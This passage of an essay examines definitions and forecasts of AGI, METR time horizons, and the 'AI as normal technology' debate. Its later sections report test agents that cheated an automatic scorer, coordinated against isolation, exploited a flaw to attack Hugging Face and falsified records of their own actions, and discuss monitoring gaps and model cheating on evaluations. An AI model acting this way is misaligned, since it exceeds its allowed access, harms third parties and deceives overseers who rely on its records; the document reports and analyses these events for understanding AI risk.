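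They argue for a limit without assuming that the AI is hostile. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. They want the standards to be shared because caution puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone, and they cite OpenAI's own September pause in training its most capable models.

The proposal doesn't define a measurable level. It suggests a measure, *perplexity*, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text:

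Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, and the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction.

Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. It is a single number that changes gradually, and a company can calculate it before releasing a model. To compare companies fairly, testers would need to use the same text for every model, preferably text that none had trained on, and correct for differences in how the models divide text into tokens.

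Perplexity is much less suitable for measuring how far AI exceeds *people*. A person who had to assign exact probabilities to the next word of thousands of documents would probably do worse than models that nobody considers superintelligent. Matching a human perplexity score therefore wouldn't show human-level intelligence, and OpenAI would need some other way to work out from a model's score how far it exceeds people. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a system gains from the software around it. Astra's two very different scores on ARC Prize's games came from the same model, so its perplexity would be the same for both. OpenAI would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations.

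For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, or how well people can still follow what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki called for shared measures of AI progress and monitoring. Monitorability is a sensible condition for going further, but it doesn't determine where the threshold is. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal also doesn't specify who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one didn't. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

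OpenAI's 2023 proposal was more specific about enforcement. It suggested that an international authority inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth in AI capabilities. OpenAI also warned against diluting the focus on superintelligence by applying the same standards to much weaker technology. That warning was about regulation, but the federal government has since diluted the word "superintelligence" in a similar way.

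A limit defined relative to people also depends on which people are chosen and what help they have. In his interview with Kantrowitz, Altman compared superintelligence with a person who could use AI. If the new limit used that comparison, it would rise whenever a better AI assistant came out, because the assistant would make people more capable. The companies could keep raising their own limit by releasing better products. To prevent this, they would have to compare AI with people working unaided, or with people using the AI available in a fixed year.

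## Does dropping the term make forecasts clearer?

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the definition, as Toner said. In published forecasts, changing the definition can move the date by years or even decades. If the word causes most of the confusion, forecasters could avoid that confusion by asking about something more specific.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have been answering two questions about general AI since 2020. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single system that can do four quite different things. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the system has to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the maths part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), do well on a language comprehension test, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* without excessive training data.

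Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to get through a two-hour conversation, with images and sound as well as text, while judges try to expose it as a machine. The system also needs enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions.

In August 2025, the median forecasts were April 2027 for the easier question and July 2032 for the harder one. By July 2026, they were August 2028 and October 2032. The choice of question therefore changes the forecast by four or five years, even though the same website hosts both questions and both describe a "general AI system".

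The forecast for the easier milestone moved 16 months further away during 11 months in which AI improved a great deal. One possible reason is that someone has to test a single system on all four parts and announce the result. One part is a video game from 1984, and companies gain little from publishing their scores on it. If so, the forecast is partly about whether anyone will run the full test.

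There is also plenty of uncertainty within a single definition. In August 2025, forecasters on the harder question put a 25% chance on a date before December 2027 and another 25% on a date after December 2041. That 14-year range is well over twice the gap between the two medians. The forecast date also depends on how a website summarises the answers. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same criteria, has shown an expected date of 2036. This is an average, which a few very late dates raise much more than they would a median.

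### A high bar and a condition

A survey of AI experts in the spring of 2026 gave a much later date, 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on commercial sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not count as AGI if it were only an average architect.

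The institute's date forecasts are also conditional. Panel members estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and then the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

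Quoting 2050 by itself leaves out the 20% chance that the condition is not met. For an expert who gave exactly the median answers, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50% only when her conditional chance reached 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The median conditional chances were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the condition delays her 50% date by about seven years, to around 2057.

This question uses the term "AGI" and is still one of the clearest available, because the institute spelled out what it meant.

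Forecasts are much earlier under a looser definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent expected it around 2030, about two decades before the institute's median expert. The sample was small and the respondents were different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

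Definitions don't explain every disagreement. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks AI could match or outperform the world's best experts in almost every field in as little as 15 months, according to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*. His standard is higher than the institute's, yet his date is more than twenty years earlier. He and the institute's median expert disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they would still disagree if both dropped the term "AGI".

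One way to find such disagreements is to convert everyone's forecasts to the same definition. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* does this for 15 people and organisations, including Dario Amodei, Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, and the resulting chart still runs from 2026 to 2046. But converting forecasts takes judgement, especially when the original standard is as demanding as Hassabis's. Even the article does not keep to one definition. Its title refers to *all* cognitive labour, the caption under its chart to *most* cognitive labour, and the chart's heading to AGI.

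### Two questions that don't mention AGI

The largest gap between definitions comes from a survey whose main questions avoid the term. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about two events:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers.
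- **Full automation of labour** arrives when unaided machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, respondents were to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

These sound like almost the same event. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and cutting, so machines that could do every task should be able to do the surgeon's job as well. Yet the researchers gave a 50% chance of the first event by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The gap has been there in every round:

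| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the survey round published in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Only 10% of the invited researchers responded, which left 1,580 usable answers. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey used to find researchers. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

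Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then think of a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Picturing a machine doing such a hard job may well lead people to give a later date.

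The form of the question also affects forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance of it happening within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Although both groups had the same definition, the first group's answers to the question about tasks put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

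The answers to AI Impacts' survey also need further analysis to produce a single date. The organisation's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, changes some of the statistical methods, and gets a median of 2073. It also finds that people have reported the result for tasks far more widely than the result for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier of the two dates.

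Dropping "AGI" would not have fixed any of this, because the term wasn't in either definition. Even when a careful definition makes a question clear, people's answers may still depend on what they were thinking about just before.

### When forecasters agree on the trend

It is easiest to calculate how a definition changes a forecast date by using a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people four hours, the model has a 50% time horizon of four hours. The four hours refers to the people's working time, and the model may finish much faster.

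Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR put the doubling time at about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025, and several more recent estimates are close to four. If the horizon is h hours now and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches H hours is:

t = d × log₂(H ÷ h)

Suppose today's horizon is 16 hours and two forecasters agree on the trend. One would call a system AGI when it can do 40-hour tasks, about a week of work, while the other would wait for 2,000-hour tasks, about a year.

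| Threshold | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour tasks | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 2,000-hour tasks | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Difference | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |

The two forecasters would give dates about two years apart on the faster trend and more than three years apart on the slower one, even though they agree about AI. Today's horizon doesn't affect the gap, which is the time the horizon takes to grow 50-fold, from 40 hours to 2,000.

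Forecasters who mean the same thing by AGI can still give different dates. If two people both set the threshold at 2,000 hours, but one expects a doubling every four months and the other every seven, their dates are 21 months apart. Someone who hears only that one forecaster expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2031 can't tell whether they disagree about the speed of progress or the meaning of the term.

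This didn't matter much when most people thought AGI was fifty years away, which fits Irving's comparison with the Bay Area, but it matters a lot when a forecast spans only two to four years.

Forecast dates also depend on the required success rate. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At a four-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would take at least nine months to reach the current 50% horizon. A company that wants AI to do a job without supervision will probably care more about the 80% horizon, or about a 99% horizon, which would be even shorter.

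The example also assumes that the trend continues and that people would judge AGI by the length of software tasks. Hassabis wouldn't, and under his definition the remaining time would depend on discoveries that nobody can predict from a chart.

### Forecasting milestones separately

Forecasters can predict when AI will reach each of several milestones instead of giving a single date. The AI Futures Project, which models AI progress, starts with the *automated coder*. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later milestones include AI that can take over all of AI research, AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally superintelligence.

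Forecasting each stage separately shows where two people disagree. Suppose both give a 60% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2028. If that happens, one forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI will take over the rest of AI research within two years. The other sees a 20% chance, because experiments need chips and better code can't supply them. The chance of both steps happening on schedule is therefore 42% for the first forecaster and 12% for the second. Since they agree about coding, they can look for evidence about chips. If each had given only a date for AGI, they might have argued about coding without realizing they agreed on it.

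Dropping the term also makes it easier to see why someone has changed their mind. In the spring of 2026, two of the group's forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from about 5.5 months, Daniel Kokotajlo to 4 and Eli Lifland to 4.5. Over the seven doublings in the longer example above, going from 5.5 months to 4 would bring the date forward by about ten months. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend and that newly tested models had kept to it. A reader who doubts METR's tasks can therefore see that the doubling time is the part of the forecast to discount.

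The automated coder milestone is hard to verify in practice because no company is likely to face that choice. A company can keep both its engineers and its AI, so outsiders would have to rely on what its managers say they would do. (The definition also refers to "an AGI company", so the group still uses the term for businesses, though not for the milestone.) A measure of work already done is easier to check. For instance, Anthropic has rated its own research on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

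Precise questions can reveal expectations that a date for AGI would hide. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. When the survey began in April 2026, the best model reached that rate on tasks of an hour and a half. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings away, which would take about 17 months, until September 2027, even on the slower trend of one doubling every seven months. The experts were therefore either predicting a sharp slowdown or hadn't worked out what their answer implied, and their median AGI date of 2050 would not have revealed this.

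Such a forecast is also easy to check. The median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress in this way find out within a year, while a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2050 may take decades to check.

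The Forecasting Research Institute also devoted an earlier round to direct questions about AI-driven research and its effects on technology companies, because some experts expect such research to cause an explosion in AI's abilities. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes that round.

People still disagree when questions are more precise, though. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the institute's early questions, about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. The panel answers carefully worded questions, so much of that disagreement is presumably about AI rather than the meaning of words.

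Some recent forecasts don't use the term. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. "Months-long" could mean two months or six, but going from two to six takes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months on the faster trend and eleven on the slower one. This is much less ambiguous than "AGI".

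The milestones can be very ordinary. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member at the research group Epoch AI considers the task of copying an article from Google Docs to two websites. An AI agent copied some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026, though very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Anyone can understand and check this prediction. The writer adds that AI could do all the tasks in the article without taking the job, so people may learn little from specific forecasts about what they wanted to know.

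### The costs of changing the question

An old question can be useful even if it is badly worded, because people's answers over the years show how opinion has changed. Grace and colleagues used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence in 2022 and 2023, so they could report that the forecast date had moved 13 years closer. If they had switched to a clearer definition in 2023, nobody could have told how much of the change was due to the new wording. On the easier of the two website questions, the forecast was 2036 in early 2021 and 2027 by August 2025. This is good evidence that forecasters came to expect faster progress, even if *Montezuma's Revenge* is a poor test of intelligence.

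Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by asking old and new questions side by side for a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The question doesn't mention AGI, so it will still make sense if the term disappears.

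Specific measures also stop being reliable as models improve. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet say when a model has reached the 40-hour threshold in the example, let alone the 2,000-hour one. Longer tasks are expensive to create. To time a 2,000-hour task, METR would have to pay a skilled person to work on it for a year, and preferably several people, since one might be unusually slow. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in that year. The term "AGI" has avoided this problem only because no measurement was attached to it.

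Even an exact number can be disputed. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it gets the automatic checker to accept its answer without doing the work. It is reasonable to count such an attempt as a failure, because nobody would want to pay for the result. But doing so every time could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly.

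The highest of those figures is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of rule for scoring cheating shifts the result by about 18 months of progress, nearly as much as the choice between a week's work and a year's work. A forecaster who had predicted a 40-hour horizon by mid-2026 would have been right by two of METR's figures and wrong by the third. Unlike people arguing about AGI, she could settle the matter by choosing a scoring rule, and she could include that rule in the next forecasting question.

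## Would reaching AGI be a turning point at all?

The date of AGI matters mainly if something important changes when it arrives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think very little would change. In May 2025, after some commentators had called OpenAI's new model o3 a kind of AGI, they argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is "not a milestone" because no particular level of ability would suddenly transform the economy, the balance of power between countries or the danger from AI.

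A month earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate species. The name caused some confusion, so their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, since electricity transformed the world and still counts as normal in their sense.

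### Why AGI might not be like the atomic bomb

AI Snake Oil argues that AGI's arrival will be less obvious than the atomic bomb's and its effects less sudden, although many people expect AGI to match the bomb in both respects. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could treat the bomb as a milestone because nobody who saw it explode could doubt that it worked, and because its use had immediate effects. It helped to end the Second World War quickly and changed relations between the great powers for decades.

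o3 already showed that AGI might not be obvious. The economist Tyler Cowen thought he knew AGI when he saw it, and that he had seen it, while other people thought o3 only slightly better than earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent system built in the same way. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine and run it. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. Some definitions would make it AGI and others wouldn't.

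Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a better definition would help. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by its effect on paid work, which they would find very useful if anyone could apply it. But whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on laws, products and employers as well as on the system. For example, an AI can't do everything a medical researcher does if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. Nobody could be sure that an AI had met the definition until businesses had adopted AI almost everywhere, and by then the announcement would be of little use.

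Other definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands causes as people do. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they rely on behavioural tests. But developers keep building systems that pass these tests without humanlike understanding. The most common definitions use test scores, which are easy to check but encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests and may not be useful for anything else.

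This is a good argument against relying on an announcement of AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI would be unimportant. The first human infection with the virus that causes Covid-19 was a turning point, even though nobody observed it and there would have been no agreed way to identify its significance that day. To show that AGI wouldn't be a turning point, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their claim about its effects.

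### Slow diffusion

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. Steam power, for example, was invented in the Roman Empire but did not lead to an industrial revolution there. Before a hospital can benefit from a better AI model, somebody has to turn the model into a product, train the staff, reorganise their work and satisfy the regulators. AI Snake Oil points out that electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long.

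Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to jobs. They don't expect sudden mass unemployment when AI outperforms people at most existing work, because as machines make some kinds of work cheap, people can move to work that nobody has automated yet. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. A lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades, and the country that uses AI best may gain more than the one that invents it.

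The outside world may slow the development of AI too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discusses his example of a program that books travel. The program has to deal with real customers to encounter the failures it needs to learn from. Collecting those failures takes time, and few people want to lose a holiday so that the program can improve.

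Evidence on adoption in 2026 mostly fits this picture. According to US Census figures, about 18% of firms were using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found faster growth among large companies. Of those with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

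These figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI. *AI as Normal Technology* cited a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The new figures also can't show whether more capable models spread faster, because both surveys came out before OpenAI released Astra in September.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, replies that diffusion may well be slow, but that slow adoption reflects the habits of institutions and doesn't show what the world will be like in fifty years. The essay also disputes the comparison with older inventions. Smartphones and social media spread within years, and earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. The essay quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a small river looks mighty to a man who has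 never seen a larger one. People who have lived through only the arrival of the internet may likewise underestimate how big a technological change can be.

That is a reasonable objection to the word "normal", but most of it doesn't affect the argument about milestones. A change can be larger than any before it and still have no turning point. City dwellers grew from a small minority of the world's population to a majority over two centuries, and nobody would name a particular day when that change became important.

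A more damaging reply is that slow diffusion delays some effects of AI much more than others. A hospital needs new products, training and permission before it can use a model, but a company that builds models can use them in its own research right away, and criminals can use them without a regulator's approval.

### The exception for recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reply. They expect the cost of computing power, the time it takes to collect real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas to limit AI research, even if AI does much of the work. But they admit in AI Snake Oil that they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement might lead to unbounded speedups in AI methods. This could cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if most industries adopted the results slowly. They therefore think early warning systems for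 recursive self-improvement are important. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't serve this purpose, because a system could be AGI and still be far from recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without being AGI.

This concession matters more than its place in the essay suggests. The essay's subtitle claims there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", but recursive self-improvement might well be one. That leaves the narrower claim that AGI, as people usually define it, isn't the threshold to watch. This claim is still useful, and people who are much more worried about AI could accept it. Some AI companies already track how much of their own research AI does, which is closer to the warning Narayanan and Kapoor want than any announcement of AGI would be.

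### Capability and power

AI Snake Oil's other argument concerns loss of control. It distinguishes *capability*, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from *power*, the ability to change the environment. Capability belongs to the system, while power depends on what people allow the system to do. Suppose a bank uses a model to prepare payments. The bank can have a clerk approve each payment, or give the model the passwords and let it send the money. The model is equally capable in both cases but has much more power in the second.

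Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes what a system can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, with what somebody has to let it do, such as ordering materials and giving directions to people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is no level of capability beyond which people can no longer keep AI as a tool under their control. They expect businesses to have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and governments can strengthen these incentives with regulation where necessary.

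*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that intelligence has always helped people gain power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the world's most powerful people aren't its cleverest, which seems true. But those people benefit from intelligence by hiring others who have it, such as physicists, and an AI system could do the same by hiring people or using other AI systems.

The two sides also disagree about whether human oversight will be worth much. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than *people using AI*. The critic replies that this is true only because any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human-AI team. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, argued until at least 2017 that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the essay, the person had become useless by around 2013.

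Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because it rewards speed. In many other areas, they think people already perform about as well as the world's randomness allows. The critic answers that people could predict protein structures with about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good counterexample to the idea that human performance is a general limit, but we can't infer from it where the limit lies in areas such as politics or war, where a plan's success depends on many other people's choices.

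### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the argument about power much more directly. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which didn't pay them but could remove confidential information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate through a shared message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

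OpenAI had unintentionally set many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Once the attack gathered pace, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they expected it to help the group. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Together, the agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

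PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that Hugging Face alerted the FBI and described the attack as "different from anything we had handled before". The damage seems to have been fairly small. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test.

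OpenAI had not chosen to give the agents this much power. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* contrasts the incident with similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, where badly configured tests gave models internet access. OpenAI's models got access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Their ability to find software flaws gave them power that OpenAI had tried to withhold. An AI system's power can therefore depend partly on its capability, which makes the two harder to separate than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025.

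### Was it only a failure of oversight?

A defender of their view can answer that OpenAI designed the test badly and failed to supervise it. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) blames the recent incidents on poor engineering and oversight, which companies can improve with standard isolation and continuous monitoring. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) also describes the safeguards as insufficient, but doesn't treat this as reassuring, because other developers then discovered similar incidents that they had missed or not disclosed.

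Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, gave their own answer in September. They agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. (The security expert Bruce Schneier had already asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer-crime law. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.)

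But they don't consider control a solved problem. As agents improve, companies will have to keep developing better methods, turn them into usable tools and make sure their staff use them.

This answer is probably right about the July attack, but it depends on a less comfortable assumption than the original argument did. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected business incentives to stop companies from deploying AI without proper oversight. A year later, one of the richest AI companies had failed to take known precautions against its own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly uneven progress could produce strong hacking skills.

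They also concede that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. This matters for the argument about diffusion because the agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, without needing customers, new products or a retrained workforce. Slow adoption may give people decades to adjust to AI in offices and hospitals, but it doesn't protect them from a model that escapes before its release.

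The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses a phrase the sociologist Charles Perrow made famous. A "normal accident" is an accident that a complicated, tightly connected system will produce sooner or later, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the description fits, better precautions would make such attacks rarer but wouldn't rule them out. This sense of "normal" is much less comforting than the one in *AI as Normal Technology*.

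Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will grow continuously rather than in a sudden leap. Agents misbehaved in public while they were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding their actions, which gave companies and governments time to respond. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators agrees that the attack was a warning but says it "might be the last one we get".

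The evidence on concealment is mixed. The agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Still, the continuity argument relies on people noticing small incidents before large ones happen. If agents get better at falsifying records, a year with few reported incidents would not show that companies had fixed the problem, because they might have stopped detecting it.

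### Are people rationing AI's power?

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They say that nobody has a mature system for monitoring agents at this scale. Checking a model's output as it appears can add more than 20% to running costs, and the people who review security alerts already receive thousands a day. In March, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

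There are some signs of the caution Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026*, Tim Chang of the security company Thales said some organisations don't deploy agents where they have no solution to the security problems. But in the same article, Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne said agents move too fast for companies to rely on a person checking each step.

The rise to 65% suggests that people are giving AI more power before they have good ways to watch it. It doesn't directly measure unsupervised power, because an agent that can edit files may still work under close supervision. Giving AI this power remains a human choice, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist, but it would be risky to count on everyone choosing well, particularly when a competitor can save money by skipping the checks.

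### Did September's announcements change anything?

AI Snake Oil claims that a declaration of AGI is "not actionable", meaning that it has no implications for how businesses should plan, how governments should react or what safety measures people need. This wasn't quite true when the essay appeared, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still contained its AGI clause. A declaration can matter a great deal if someone has attached consequences to it in advance. By the time Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had apparently removed those consequences.

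Companies and governments changed course in 2026, but reportedly because of other events. In July, before either announcement, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. According to the newsletter Platformer, the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones.

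Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, traces September's policy debate to the Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* also dates the wave of public fear from Coxon's resignation on 8 September. OpenAI later withheld a model over safety concerns. Anthropic also said it was delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure, according to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had warned of significant harm from AI the week before, after an apparently AI-aided attack forced a government ministry offline.

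These reports don't prove that the announcements had no effect. They record what journalists and commentators thought was important, and an executive might have been influenced by the claim that AGI had arrived but not mentioned it. Any effect is also hard to isolate because, according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*, the two declarations, OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's warning about swarms of rogue agents all came within about ten days.

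Share prices would be little help in judging how investors reacted to Brockman's and Huang's statements. Brockman spoke at the launch of Astra, so investors who bought or sold that day could have been reacting to the model itself. Huang posted his message on a Sunday, and the Monday was a public holiday in the United States. American stock markets reopened on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so the resignation could also have affected prices.

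Even people who accept that AGI has arrived needn't respond dramatically. Forrester agrees that it has, but only at the lowest of its four stages, which it had predicted would arrive between 2026 and 2030. A company that took this verdict seriously would still have to decide which jobs to give the system and who should supervise it, just as it would if nobody called the system AGI.

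## Which capability thresholds do arguments about AI risk rely on?

The main arguments about AI risk depend on AI becoming good at specific things: doing AI research, helping people carry out attacks, or pursuing aims its developers didn't intend while resisting correction. The arguments don't require AI to match people at everything, so these capabilities may be thresholds to watch even if AGI isn't.

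### AI that does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

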